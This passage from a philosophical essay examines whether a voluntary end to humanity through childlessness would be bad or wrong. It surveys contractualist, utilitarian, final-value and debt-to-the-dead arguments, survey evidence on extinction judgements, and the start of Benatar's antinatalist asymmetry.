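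### Could possible people have a complaint?

This defence fails if people who never come into existence have claims of their own. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that nothing in contractualism excludes such claims. They point to people's interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens. They therefore think Finneron-Burns moves too quickly from the idea that we wrong people by ignoring their interests to the idea that we wrong only people who bear a burden.

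Beard and Kaczmarek develop a suggestion from Derek Parfit's last paper, similar to McMahan's view, that coming into existence can be good for a person without being *better* for her than never existing. Suppose a couple could have conceived a daughter who would have had a happy life, but did not. The couple failed to bring about an outcome that would have been good for her, and Beard and Kaczmarek think this failure could be a ground for reasonable rejection. Their argument does not assign her non-existence a value of zero, which they think would make failing to create her the same sort of harm as making an existing person's good life merely neutral.

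Beard and Kaczmarek also reply to Weinberg's point that existence is not an interest. A child who would live in agony has a complaint against being created, and her complaint is about the kind of life she would have, not about existence as such. If a burden can count even though it comes with existence, they see no reason why a benefit should not. Finneron-Burns can answer that the child in agony exists to complain if her parents go ahead, whereas a happy child whose parents decide against having her never does. The two sides disagree about whether the person with the complaint must exist in the world where the act takes place. Beard and Kaczmarek think it is enough that she would exist in the alternative world, and that insisting on burdens assumes what Finneron-Burns needs to prove. But they do not claim to have refuted her, and they regard the denial that possible people have claims as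 one of several legitimate positions for a contractualist.

Finneron-Burns also argues that if possible people could object to not being created, almost everyone would constantly be doing wrong. Who is born depends on exactly when their parents conceive, so even a decision as trivial as whether to take a walk can change which people exist. Suppose principles *A* and *B* would lead to different sets of future people. Those who would exist only under *B* could reject *A* because it keeps them from existing, and those who would exist only under *A* could reject *B* for the same reason. Every principle could be rejected, so both taking the walk and staying at home would be wrong.

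She admits that this is not enough on its own, since a critic could conclude that contractualism cannot handle future generations, rather than that possible people have no claims. The argument is also weaker than it looks because Scanlon's test is comparative. If the objections on each side are equally strong, neither side's should be decisive, and the interests of existing people can settle the matter. Finneron-Burns treats equal claims similarly when she says that a coin toss between English and history students for a scholarship would be justifiable to both groups. Beard and Kaczmarek also reply that claims to be created may carry less weight than the claims of existing people, because failing to give someone a good life differs in kind from making someone's life worse.

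Unlike taking a walk, having no child at all benefits no rival set of possible people. If *A* permits childlessness and everyone remains childless, *S*<sub>A</sub> is empty and contains nothing to cancel the objections of *S*<sub>B</sub>. So Finneron-Burns's charge still holds in a narrower form. Any couple who could have another happy child, but don't, would face that child's objection.

Beard and Kaczmarek can avoid condemning ordinary childless couples by making a possible child's claim weak enough for the couple's wishes to outweigh it. But then the claim is also too weak to make a voluntary ending wrong, because each couple faces the same kind of claim and has the same kind of reason to refuse. Scanlon's theory does not allow claims to be added together, so it makes no difference that there are billions of them. The child's claim might outweigh a couple's reason for refusing if that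 reason was only a slight preference for quiet, but this would be equally true of one couple in a crowded world and the last couple on Earth. To explain why a universal refusal would be worse than an ordinary one, Beard and Kaczmarek would have to count the missing lives together, which Scanlon's test does not allow.

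## The further loss of future lives

Utilitarians do count the missing lives together. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", yet he did not object to individuals staying single or childless. In *Methods of Ethics*, he says that common sense recognises no independent duty for people in general to marry. They have reason to marry so far as it is prudent or does good to others, and law and custom leave the decision to them.

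Sidgwick explained how an act can be harmless when one person does it and disastrous when everyone does. An army walking over a bridge might break it, but that doesn't mean a single traveller's crossing tends to destroy it. Kant had held that an act is right only if the agent could will everyone to act on the same principle. Sidgwick accepted a version of this test that allowed the principle to include the agent's belief that few others will do the same. A woman who stays childless while many others have children can act on such a principle, but her belief would be false if the whole population had given up having children.

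The bridge comparison is imperfect for a utilitarian. A single traveller does the bridge no harm, but if happy lives make the world better, each person who declines to have a happy child leaves the world slightly worse than it could have been. Sidgwick can reply that in a crowded country, another child may reduce other people's happiness by as much as the child gains. But this reply weakens as the population falls, so on his theory the same choice to remain childless becomes less innocent over time.

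### Peace and two wars

Derek Parfit ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nobody disputes that this order runs from best to worst. Parfit asked whether the greater difference lies between peace and the war with survivors, or between the two wars. He expected most people to say the first, but he thought the second was much greater. Schubert (2018), in *Psychology of existential risk*, points out that Parfit was proposing a psychological hypothesis as well as making an ethical claim, and that either could be true without the other.

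With today's population, a war that kills everyone would cause only 80 million more deaths than a war that kills 99% of people, but it would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have descended from those 80 million. Parfit thought those descendants could be extremely numerous, since civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth could remain habitable for a very long time.

Parfit's argument assumes that the survivors would probably recover. If they had only a one in ten chance of rebuilding, the war that spared them would already have destroyed nine tenths of humanity's expected future, and killing them would remove only the remaining tenth. So when the lost future lives greatly outnumber the people killed, his judgement holds only if the chance of recovery is better than about one half.

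The theory most often associated with this argument is the Total View, on which one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total welfare. Sidgwick had already thought that a population should keep growing past the point where average happiness is highest, as long as total happiness continues to rise. For example, ten people with a welfare of 10 each have a total of 100, while twelve people with a welfare of 9 each have a total of 108, so the larger group is better on this view.

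On this view, and leaving animals aside, the badness of Being Extinct is

*L* = *N* × *w*

where *N* is the number of people who would otherwise have lived and *w* is their average welfare, on a scale where zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

Many philosophers reject the Total View because it implies that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than ten billion people with wonderful lives. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. But the choice in the case of extinction is between many good lives and none, so someone can reject the Total View and still think the loss is huge. Suppose a new life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some level *c*. The loss is then *N* × (*w* − *c*), which is smaller but still enormous if future people live well above that level.

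A theory that ranks outcomes by average welfare gives a very different result. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far with an average welfare of 5, and that 500 trillion more would live with an average of 6. Extinction would leave the all-time average at 5 when it could have been almost 6. If only 5 trillion more people would live, the loss would be nearly the same. If future people's average welfare would also be 5, there would be no loss. So the argument from numbers depends not only on the idea that welfare matters, but also on the idea that additional good lives make the world better, which equivalence theorists deny.

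### How many lives?

The astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) estimated *N* when writing about the cold and darkness that could follow a nuclear war, which he thought might be severe enough to kill everyone. Some people had argued that the difference between several hundred million deaths and everyone's death was only one order of magnitude. Sagan replied that this comparison counts only the people the war kills and leaves out everyone who would have come after them.

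His sum starts from roughly ten million years, which he gave as a typical period for the evolution of a successful species. He also assumed lives of about 100 years and a population that stays the same size. His total implies a population of 5 billion:

5 billion × (10 million years ÷ 100 years) = 500 trillion people

That is 62,500 times the 8 billion people alive today. Sagan compared it with the toll of a nuclear war that killed "only" hundreds of millions and concluded that the stakes of extinction were a million times greater.

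The assumption about lifespan matters less than it seems. If people lived for 200 years, there would be half as many of them, but the total years lived would be the same. The missing lives would also outnumber the people alive today even if humanity had a much shorter future. At Sagan's rate of 5 billion people per century, 8 billion more people would live in only 160 years.

Other estimates are much larger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length, 20 times Sagan's figure. Some writers imagine people living as computer simulations across the universe and arrive at 10<sup>58</sup> lives. These figures matter to longtermists, who think that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill once argued that, when evaluating actions, we can often ignore their effects in the first 100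 or even 1,000 years, except to break ties.

All of these figures depend on humanity surviving other dangers. Suppose people decide to keep having children, but there is a one percent chance in each century that something else kills everyone. Humanity can then expect to last about 100 more centuries, in which 500 billion people would live. That is still more than 60 times the present population, but only a thousandth of Sagan's figure. For humanity to expect to last ten million years, the risk has to average about 0.001 percent per century. Mogensen cites Toby Ord's argument that today's risk is too high to continue for more than a few centuries, so humanity will either reduce it or die out. The very large estimates apply only if humanity reduces it. Otherwise, the loss from a voluntary ending might be much smaller, because the future that people gave up would probably have been short.

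### The same loss without a war

None of these sums depends on how humanity ends. The same 500 trillion future lives are missing whether people die in a war or prefer not to have children. In *The fate of the Earth*, his 1982 book about nuclear weapons, Jonathan Schell distinguished the untimely death of everyone, which he called an unimaginably huge loss, from the cancellation of future generations, which he thought was a separate loss and in a sense "even huger". A voluntary end to humanity would avoid the first loss but not the second.

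If a painless catastrophe killed 8 billion people who would each have lived another 40 years, they would lose 320 billion years of life in total. On Sagan's figures, the people who would never exist as a result would have lived for 50,000 trillion years. If every year is equally good, the deaths make the catastrophe only about 0.0006 percent worse than the voluntary ending.

Many people will find this incredible, because they think there must be a bigger difference between murdering everyone and everyone choosing not to have children. A further-loss theorist can reply that the deaths are just as bad as an equivalence theorist thinks they are, and look small only beside the larger loss of future lives. She can also say that a murderer wrongs 8 billion people, while the childless population may wrong nobody. But this concerns what people do to one another. If the objection is that the two *outcomes*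 should differ more in value, she has to either accept that the difference is relatively small or deny that a year in a life that never begins counts as much as a year taken from someone who was going to live it.

### If those lives would be good

The argument assumes that future lives would be good on balance. If *w* were negative, the same 500 trillion lives would make humanity's survival a catastrophe. A larger *N* magnifies the total, whether good or bad, so the number of future lives alone cannot show that we should want humanity to survive.

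Parfit was not certain about this. In his later work he asked whether the good in human history would outweigh the suffering, and said that our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good". Mogensen observes that "might" is much weaker than "will". Ord, too, describes his hopes for the long-term future in terms of humanity's potential, and a pessimist could agree about that potential but expect people to waste it.

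The argument allows for some uncertainty. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that future lives average +1 and a 40 percent chance that they average −1. The expected average is 0.2, so over 500 trillion lives the expected loss is equivalent to 100 trillion good lives. At even odds, the expected loss is zero, and it becomes negative if misery is even slightly more likely than happiness. (Whether expected value is the right way to handle such uncertainty is also disputed.) Someone who uses Sagan's number therefore needs at least a modest reason for optimism about a period roughly two thousand times as long as recorded history.

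### What people say when asked

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's hypothesis about most people's judgements. They first surveyed 183 Americans, and 78 percent said that human extinction would be bad. Those who expected a better future tended to think extinction worse. When asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, participants gave an average answer of 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint. So they were much surer that extinction would be bad than of the premise that the argument from numbers depends on.

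In the main experiments, participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. The researchers counted those who chose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad". They used 80 percent instead of Parfit's 99 percent to make recovery more plausible.

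The samples were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students, along with 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Each participant saw one version of the question. In one version the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile and killed no one. A third asked participants to remember the long-term consequences. A fourth promised that, unless humanity died out, it would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. Schubert and colleagues found these shares judging extinction uniquely bad:

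| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | Existential risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right that most people do not think the loss of the last survivors is the greater part of the harm when a catastrophe kills everyone.

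The sterility version comes closest to a voluntary ending. With no deaths to consider, the British share doubled. The American share rose by only ten percentage points, and the difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.059). Even in Britain, a small majority thought that the greater difference was between no catastrophe and 80 percent sterility. The sterility was also involuntary, so participants might have been thinking about the grief of people who wanted children. They might also have noticed that if everyone is sterile, there will be no young people to support the old. Both concerns belong to Going Extinct, so the result does not isolate what people think about the absence of humanity.

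The version that promised a very good future had the largest effect, but it was also the only one to state that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever. Some participants may have cared more about the loss of culture than about the number of happy people.

The American study replicated every effect in the British one except the one for sterility. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked new samples the simpler question of whether extinction within a century would be good or bad. In two American surveys and one Chinese survey, between 66 and 70 percent of participants said it would be bad, between 21 and 27 percent said neither, and fewer than 10 percent said good. Participants thought painful extinction worse than painless extinction, but on average still considered painless extinction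 bad. This is only weak evidence against a pure equivalence view as an account of ordinary opinion, because a painless extinction could still be one in which everybody dies early, and most participants had been imagining a catastrophe.

People also seem reluctant to reason as Sagan and the longtermists do. Coleman and colleagues taught some participants to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences, and told them to use this method. The training did not raise the priority they gave extinction relative to issues such as health care and education.

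Philosophers' opinions are harder to report. Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* announced a survey by Torres with about 50 questions, including some about a fully voluntary extinction, but no results seem to have appeared. Readers also criticized the questions. One pointed out that calling a world without humanity "good" could mean that it is good in itself or that it is better than a world with people. Another said that the honest answer to many of the questions was "I simply don't know", because they depend on how the future will go.

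Surveys can test whether Parfit predicted people's reactions correctly, but not whether those reactions are right. Schubert and colleagues suggest that people often neglect the long-term consequences and might find extinction uniquely bad if they reflected more, noting that participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to give that answer. They may be right, but an equivalence theorist could reply that the reminder encouraged participants to treat missing generations as a loss without giving them a reason to. The public's first answer seems too unstable to give either side much support, since it changes when the experimenter adds a few sentences.

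### A duty to have children?

If a voluntary ending would be a catastrophe, perhaps people have a duty to prevent it by having children, and perhaps governments may enforce that duty. Torres and a co-author have raised this worry about medicine, suggesting that health professionals who agreed with Sidgwick might be inclined to stop people from getting contraceptives if a falling population ever seemed to threaten the species. An equivalence theorist would not be tempted to do this, and may think that doctors should provide contraception even if this eventually leads to extinction.

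The badness of extinction is not enough to justify a ban on contraception. Even if people had a duty to prevent extinction by having children they do not want, others would not necessarily be entitled to force them to do so. A person can accept *L* = *N* × *w* and reject both the duty and its enforcement. Similarly, it is very bad when someone dies because no kidney is available, but hardly anyone thinks that a hospital may take one from a person without consent.

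A strict utilitarian cannot use this reply, because she thinks the right act is whichever produces the best outcome. But she has to count the misery of forced pregnancy, the fear of living under a government that imposes it, and the prospects of children whose parents did not want them. Sidgwick warned that a utilitarian who adopts a new moral rule should hesitate before imposing it on others, because condemning people causes distress and may provoke a reaction against the rule.

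The conflict would also arise much less often than it seems. Even on the highest estimate of how many people a population needs to avoid dying out, 40,000 would be enough, which is 0.0005 percent of the people alive today. If that many wanted children and could raise them together, everybody else could remain childless without ending humanity. If their population doubled every century, it would exceed 5 billion after 1,700 years, which is very little compared with ten million. So a further-loss theorist who worries about extinction has reason to help those who want children, perhaps with money or childcare, and to try to persuade some of the others, but no reason to force billions of reluctant couples to become parents.

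The Total View treats every missing happy life as a loss, whether or not humanity survives. It therefore implies that each couple has some reason to have another child today, if the child would be happy and others would not lose more wellbeing than the child gained. Anyone who finds this too demanding has to add a permission to put one's own life first, because the Total View does not include one.

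The case is difficult if no one wants children and persuasion fails. Forcing a few tens of thousands of people to become parents might then be the only way to secure 500 trillion lives. Someone who thinks that rights against such treatment are absolute can reject this coercion. But many people think that rights can be overridden when enough is at stake, and would allow a government to confine a few healthy people to stop a plague that would kill millions. If they also accept Sagan's sum, they need to explain why creating lives cannot justify coercion as saving lives can.

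## The further loss of humanity itself, its projects and its past

Someone can reject Sagan's sum and still think that a voluntary end to humanity would be a great loss. Many people see no reason to have a child for the sake of the child's happiness, yet would be dismayed if there were never any more children. Several philosophers have tried to reconcile these attitudes by identifying something extinction would destroy other than happy lives. If they succeed, *L* is positive even if the 500 trillion missing lives count for nothing.

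### Sustaining humanity without multiplying people

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, asks what moral reasons we have to ensure that humanity survives in the long term. He contrasts the utilitarian answer with the idea that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not only because it is useful to someone. In a passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, he says that what is special about humanity includes complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history. Great works of art and wonders of nature also have final value, and Frick thinks that responding properly to such things involves being disposed to ensure their survival.

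Wanting something to survive is different from wanting more of it. A person who values the Great Sphinx of Giza wants to protect it, but need not want anyone to build more Sphinxes. Similarly, Frick thinks a reason to make humanity last is not a reason to make it more numerous. Someone who holds the Total View can't draw this distinction. Suppose Sagan's 500 trillion people could either live over ten million years or all live at once, in one generation that has no children. If they would be equally happy either way, the two histories are equally good on the Total View. Frick can say the long history is better because humanity survives in it.

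His view also requires much less of people than the Total View does. It gives people in a crowded world no reason to have more children, and a population of a few tens of thousands might be enough to keep humanity going, though it might not be able to support orchestras and physics departments.

Frick holds that a voluntary ending would be bad because something with final value would cease to exist. It is less clear whether it would also be wrong. He argues that we have moral reasons to sustain humanity, but other reasons can outweigh them. There is a moral reason to preserve a great painting, but few people think that anyone must give up twenty years of her life to do it. The moral reasons to sustain humanity would remain even if everyone alive agreed to end it. Similarly, if everyone agreed to burn the painting, burning it might violate no one's rights, but the painting would still have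 value.

### Valuing things and wanting them to last

The value of a thing does not obviously give us a reason to make it last. People enjoy a firework display without wishing it would never end, and a good novel would be worse if it went on forever.

Samuel Scheffler's work offers an answer. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) describes his view that valuing has a conservative element, because people who value something tend to care that it lasts. This view fits the firework display too. Someone who loves fireworks is content for tonight's display to finish, but she would be sorry to hear that there would never be another. She wants the practice to last, which requires people to continue it.

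Some of the reasons Scheffler describes depend on people's existing attachments, such as a love of music or of a particular tradition. Others are "attachment-independent" and come from the value of humanity itself. These are reasons to extend the chain of generations indefinitely, provided that conditions allow people to flourish.

The difference between attachment-based and attachment-independent reasons matters if everyone agrees to stop having children. A population that no longer cared whether anything outlasted it would have lost its attachment-based reasons to continue. If its members still loved music, they would still have those reasons, but their agreement to stop would show that something else mattered more to them. An equivalence theorist can accept attachment-based reasons, since the disappointment of living people is part of Going Extinct. Only the attachment-independent reasons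 make *L* positive. Like Frick's reasons, they would still apply after a unanimous vote, and they support calling the ending bad more clearly than calling it wrong.

The philosopher Hans Jonas reached a stricter conclusion. He thought that because humans are the only known beings who can be responsible for anything, our first responsibility is to ensure that such beings continue to exist. He allowed that an individual might sometimes have a right to commit suicide, but denied that humanity could ever have one. A voluntary ending would therefore be wrong as well as bad, however many people agreed to it. Toby Ord makes a related point in a passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, calling humans "the only beings we know of that are responsive to moral reasons".

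One objection is that much of what responsible beings are needed for would disappear along with them. A town no longer has good reason to keep a fire brigade once its last building is gone. Knutzen similarly argues that our reasons to create fair institutions are reasons to make them fair if humanity continues, not reasons for humanity to continue. Probably the best reply on Jonas's behalf is that animals would remain, without the only beings capable of deciding to protect them. But the only beings who poach and farm them would also be gone, so it is unclear whether this reply favours humanity's survival.

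### What exactly would have the value?

Frick says that "cherishing, protecting, respecting, savouring" a thing does not commit anyone to wanting more instances of it. Finneron-Burns argues that if "humanity" means all human beings together, there can only ever be one instance of it, so "more instances" must mean more individual human beings. But if respecting the value of human beings does not commit us to creating more of them, we could respect it fully while letting the species die out. Frick has told her that he does not intend this conclusion.

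Finneron-Burns suggests that humanity is more like a forest than like the Sphinx. To preserve a forest, we don't have to plant other forests, but we do have to plant new trees in it as the old ones die. This analogy seems to support Frick's argument. Finneron-Burns then asks how many trees make a forest and how many people make a humanity, and compares this with asking how many grains of sand make a heap. These questions are difficult if a catastrophe leaves a handful of survivors, but not after final extinction, when no one is left.

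It is harder to say what makes humanity worth preserving. Frick imagines a world in which each generation dies and vanishes without trace before the next is born. The species survives, but cultural traditions, the sense of history and the bond between parents and children are gone, and he thinks much of what is valuable about humanity would be lost too. So the value does not seem to lie in biology. But if it lies in reasoning, art and science, other beings could in principle carry it on without us. Final extinction leaves no such beings, so the value is lost whether it lies in our biology or in these activities.

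Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies *with* reason, culture and flourishing, and is unwilling to treat the bodies as dispensable. She explains why they matter using Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. It might make no difference to the cosmos which species writes music or does physics, but it matters to us that ours does.

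This explanation makes part of humanity's value depend on our caring about our own kind. If everyone stopped caring, that part would presumably disappear, and a unanimous decision to die out might be a sign that it already had. The value of reason, art and science would remain whatever people felt, but it has no special connection with *Homo sapiens*. So it seems that if a population were indifferent enough, there would be nothing distinctively human about the loss.

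### When the lives are bad

In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) objects that any extra value of this kind will sometimes conflict with the welfare of future people, with no principled way to settle the conflict. He prefers the view that the value of humanity's future is simply the total welfare of the people in it.

Fanciullo begins with a future in which every life is miserable and nothing can improve. Extinction through childlessness seems better, and those who believe in an extra value can agree. Frick himself says that the reason to sustain humanity would presumably be "outweighed or cancelled" if our descendants' lives were not worth living. Extinction also seems better than a future in which every life is barely not worth living, but worse than one in which every life is barely worth living. Fanciullo moves from one of these futures to the other by changing one life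 at a time.

Suppose there will be 1,000 future people. A life barely worth living counts as +1 and a life barely not worth living as −1. If *V* is the extra value of humanity's existence, *g* the number of good lives and *b* the number of bad ones, then

value of continuing = *V* + (*g* − *b*)

and extinction has a value of zero. With 500 lives of each kind, welfare adds up to zero. Continuing is then worth *V*, so it is better than extinction. If one of the good lives becomes a bad one, there are 499 good lives and 501 bad ones, and total welfare is −2. The question is whether continuing is still better than extinction.

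Defenders of the extra value might say no, arguing that humanity has this value only if its members' total welfare is not negative. Fanciullo replies that *V* would then make a difference only when total welfare was exactly zero, so humanity's final value would amount to no more than the difference between one barely good life and one barely bad one.

If they say yes, there must be some point at which the bad lives outweigh *V*. If *V* is 100, that point comes when 50 lives have changed, which leaves 450 good lives and 550 bad ones. If *V* is 600, it comes when 300 have changed. Fanciullo sees no principled reason to choose one figure over the other.

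His case against the first answer is weaker than it looks. A single mark can separate passing a medical exam from failing it, but a medical career is worth much more than a mark. *V* also matters in choices that Fanciullo's comparison leaves out. Suppose we must choose between a safe future with a total welfare of 10 and a gamble with equal chances of extinction and a future with a total welfare of 100. If *V* is zero, the gamble has the higher expected value, 50 to 10. If *V* is 100, the safe future does, 110 to 100. Both futures have positive total welfare, so *V* matters here even if it disappears whenever total welfare is negative.

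It would still be odd for the whole value of humanity to vanish because one person's life became slightly worse. Frick could avoid this by saying that *V* shrinks gradually as people flourish less. That would fit his remark that we have reason to ensure that humanity survives "in a flourishing state", not that it "grimly soldiers on".

Defenders who give the second answer could say that some comparisons are imprecise. In an example Fanciullo borrows from Derek Parfit, neither Einstein nor Bach seems to have been the greater genius. But they don't seem exactly equal either, since one more paper would not have made Einstein the greater. Perhaps a future with slightly negative welfare is similarly neither better nor worse than extinction. Fanciullo finds this coherent, but points out that as more lives go bad there must be a first future that is definitely worse than extinction, and picking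 any particular one seems arbitrary.

He concedes that there may be a correct answer we cannot identify, so he has not shown that these views are false. This seems to me to greatly weaken the objection. Nobody can say exactly how many headaches are worth enduring to save a cathedral, but that is hardly evidence that cathedrals have no value apart from the pleasure they give.

Fanciullo sees it as an advantage of his view that its implications are always straightforward, but some of them are hard to accept. Owen Clifton, in an abstract posted by Queen's University, objects that a dystopia may contain more total happiness than a utopia. As in the Repugnant Conclusion, a trillion people whose lives are worth 1 each have twice the total welfare of 10 billion people whose lives are worth 50 each. Anyone who thinks losing the utopia would be the greater tragedy needs to appeal to something besides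 total welfare.

Frick faces a more serious problem, which Fanciullo's arithmetic obscures by letting 500 good lives cancel out 500 bad ones. Frick thinks that our reasons to make people happy are conditional on those people existing, so the happiness of possible people is no reason to create them. If their misery is nevertheless a reason not to create them, *V* has to outweigh all 500 bad lives by itself. Narveson's early view had the same problem with the flourishing society, and the numbers are much larger in a long future. If only one in 10,000 of Sagan's 500 trillion people had a life not worth living, there would be 50 billion such lives. Frick could reply that happy lives can offset miserable ones even though they give us no reason on their own to create anyone. Without a reply like this, humanity's final value would have to be enormous to make even a very good future worth having.

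### Unfinished business

Bennett (1978), in *On maximizing happiness*, also rejected the idea that we should create people for the sake of their happiness, on grounds much like Narveson's in 1967. Yet he took what he called a "pro-humanity stand". In a passage Knutzen quotes, he explains that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, partly because it includes "long-term endeavours that aren't yet complete".

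Bennett alluded to a possible duty to finish important business, but he regarded his wish for humanity to continue as a personal preference, not a principle that others had to accept. If it is only a preference, a population that didn't share it could stop having children without making a mistake.

Knutzen tries to give a reason for this preference. He distinguishes activities worth continuing from projects worth completing. Art has no final goal, so people can continue it but not complete it. Science has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, and people can get closer to it. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, but it discovered relativity and quantum mechanics only about a century ago and decoded its own genome only about 20 years ago. If humanity ended now, it would abandon this project while making rapid progress.

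Knutzen's view differs from Scheffler's, on which each generation could be satisfied if its culture stayed the same forever. It also differs from the Total View, because Knutzen thinks a shorter history in which humanity fulfils its cultural potential might be more meaningful than a longer, stagnant one with more total welfare. His view implies that if humanity completed all its worthwhile projects, unfinished business would no longer make extinction bad. He accepts this, since he thinks unfinished business is only one of several reasons extinction would be bad.

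Knutzen considers the objection that progress is pointless unless it makes someone's life better. On this view, people spread across the Earth would be wasting their time if they formed a beautiful pattern of lights that no one would ever see and got nothing out of it themselves. Knutzen has some sympathy with this worry, but thinks science is different because it aims at something worth having and gives meaning to the people who take part. Even if scientific progress made future people no better off, he would still find it meaningful for them to discover a unified theory of physics or learn how common intelligent life is. This example is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already believe that some things matter apart from welfare.

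Knutzen's argument supports the claim that a voluntary ending would be bad and gives people some reason to avoid it, but it does not show that anyone who declined to have children would act wrongly. A voluntary ending would also do less damage of this kind than a sudden catastrophe, because people would have several decades to finish what they could. They might even keep having children until physics was complete.

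Unanimous agreement would not directly cancel the reason, because on Knutzen's view the value of the project does not depend on any particular person finding it meaningful. He does suggest, however, that a collective project may need enough of its participants to care about it. If only living people count as participants, a population bored with physics might have no unfinished business in physics. But Knutzen compares science to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes, in which the early runners belong to the team as much as the late ones do. If past physicists such as Newton still count as participants, the living can't make the project meaningless just by losing interest.

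### Debts to the dead

Knutzen is sceptical that we owe it to Newton, or to anyone else in the past, to keep humanity going. Kaczmarek and Beard think we do have such obligations. *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, which first made their case in 2020, begins it with Jeff, who needs a new liver through no fault of his own. A stranger, Michael, donates part of his own, which shortens his life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later.

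Kaczmarek and Beard argue that if someone goes beyond the call of duty and makes a great sacrifice, reasonably judging that it will enable another person to achieve a greater good, the beneficiary wrongs them by failing to promote that good. Many people in the past made great sacrifices for later generations, and those sacrifices will have achieved less if there are no later generations. On this view, letting humanity die out would wrong the dead, even though it would not make them worse off. Since the dead actually existed, this gives contractualists a possible complaint against a voluntary ending without appealing to people who never exist.

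Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, replied that it is unclear what realising the benefits of a sacrifice involves. She also argued that the case against extinction relies on an unsupported assumption about "existential benefits", the benefits people supposedly receive by coming into existence. According to Kaczmarek and Beard, she also argued that we cannot betray the trust of the dead because trust requires a prior agreement. For example, if she gave her neighbours a million dollars hoping they would save it for their children's education, and they spent it on a new kitchen, they would not have betrayed her trust.

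In their reply, Kaczmarek and Beard say that the neighbours do betray her trust, but with adequate justification. Trust in their sense doesn't require an agreement, only an expectation that the beneficiaries will respond to the moral reasons the sacrifice creates. They also argue that sacrifices are worthwhile by degrees, with no line between those that were worthwhile and those that were not, and that it is always better for a sacrifice to achieve more, however much it has already achieved.

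This last claim seems too strong. A soldier who died to protect her grandchildren got what she died for if they lived long and free lives. On Kaczmarek and Beard's account, her death would still give people a million years later some reason to have children. To avoid this, Kaczmarek and Beard would need to say that such reasons fade with time, or that later generations matter less to the worth of a sacrifice that wasn't made with them in mind.

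Kaczmarek and Beard appeal to gratitude to defend the idea of existential benefits. In the Cold War, Stanislav Petrov disobeyed orders during a false alarm and may have averted a nuclear war. Many people alive today would never have been born if that war had happened, so he did not make them better off than they would otherwise have been. But they are grateful to him, and Kaczmarek and Beard think this makes sense only if coming into existence can benefit a person. An opponent could say that people are grateful on behalf of the millions already alive whom Petrov may have saved. Kaczmarek and Beard add that their argument doesn't require existential benefits to give us moral reasons directly. In their view, good future lives make past sacrifices more worthwhile, and we have reason to bring such lives about for the sake of the people who made those sacrifices.

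Their view is mainly about whether ending humanity would be wrong, and someone could accept it without thinking that an empty world is bad in itself. A unanimous decision by the living also seems less relevant on this view than on the others, because people who owe a debt cannot cancel it by agreeing among themselves.

But the debt may be too weak to settle what people should do. Kaczmarek and Beard say that its force depends partly on how much people must sacrifice to honour it, and that nobody has to sacrifice more than the benefactor did. They also excuse the neighbours for preferring a new kitchen to their children's education. If wanting a kitchen badly enough is an adequate justification, not wanting to spend twenty years raising a child should be one too. The debt would be decisive only for people who could continue the species with little sacrifice, such as couples who would quite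 like a child but never get round to having one.

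## The view that human absence would be better, and Benatar's asymmetry

Pro-extinctionists think *L* is negative, so a voluntary ending would be better than humanity's survival. The best-known defender of this view, the South African philosopher David Benatar, argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a serious harm, and that it would be better if no new people were born and humanity died out as a result.

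The case for human absence starts from a premise equivalence theorists accept, that people who are never conceived miss nothing. If humanity continues, some people will lose their children or die slowly in agony. Ending humanity would prevent this, and nobody would miss the good things that continuing would have brought. Many parents would do almost anything to spare a child from suffering, but the only certain way is not to have the child. Benatar adds that suffering multiplies down the generations. If every couple has three children, one couple will have 88,572 descendants over ten generations, all of whom will suffer in some way.

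Benatar is an antinatalist, someone who thinks it is wrong to have children. As Roberts describes this position, people would be obliged to choose extinction even if everyone born later would be happy and make nobody else worse off.

### The four boxes

Benatar compares a scenario in which a person exists with one in which she never does, using pain and pleasure as examples of harms and benefits.

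| | She exists | She never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good, even if no one enjoys its absence |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad, because its absence deprives no one |

Hardly anyone disputes the left-hand column. The labels in the right-hand column are comparative. Absent pain is "good" because it is better than the pain she would have had, and absent pleasure is "not bad" because it is no worse than the pleasure she would have had.

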